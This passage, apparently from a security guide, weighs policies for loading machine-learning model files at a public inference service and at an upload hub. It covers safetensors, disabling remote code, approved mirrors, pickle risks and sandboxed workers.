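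A public inference service runs a small number of models that its operator chooses in advance, and a break-in could expose many users' data. It can use the strictest rules: safetensors files, architectures built into the server, remote code off, and a mirror that accepts only approved versions. These rules occasionally delay the launch of a new model. If the delay would hurt the business too much, the operator can review the publisher's code at one commit and build it into the server's image, instead of letting the server download it. An operator who also wants strict kernel rules has to compile models in advance, because those rules block just-in-time compilation for CPUs.

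A hub that processes strangers' uploads can allow the fewest exceptions. Anyone can open an account, so approving publishers gives little protection, and uploads arrive too fast for people to review. The hub's workers should not run code from uploads and should refuse files that need it, even if some previews and conversions then fail. Per-library policies could let a hub inspect more pickle files, but an attacker can make as many attempts as the hub allows uploads, so each worker would still need a sandbox without useful credentials. The hub can still distribute models that it refuses to load, as long as it tells users which files can run code.
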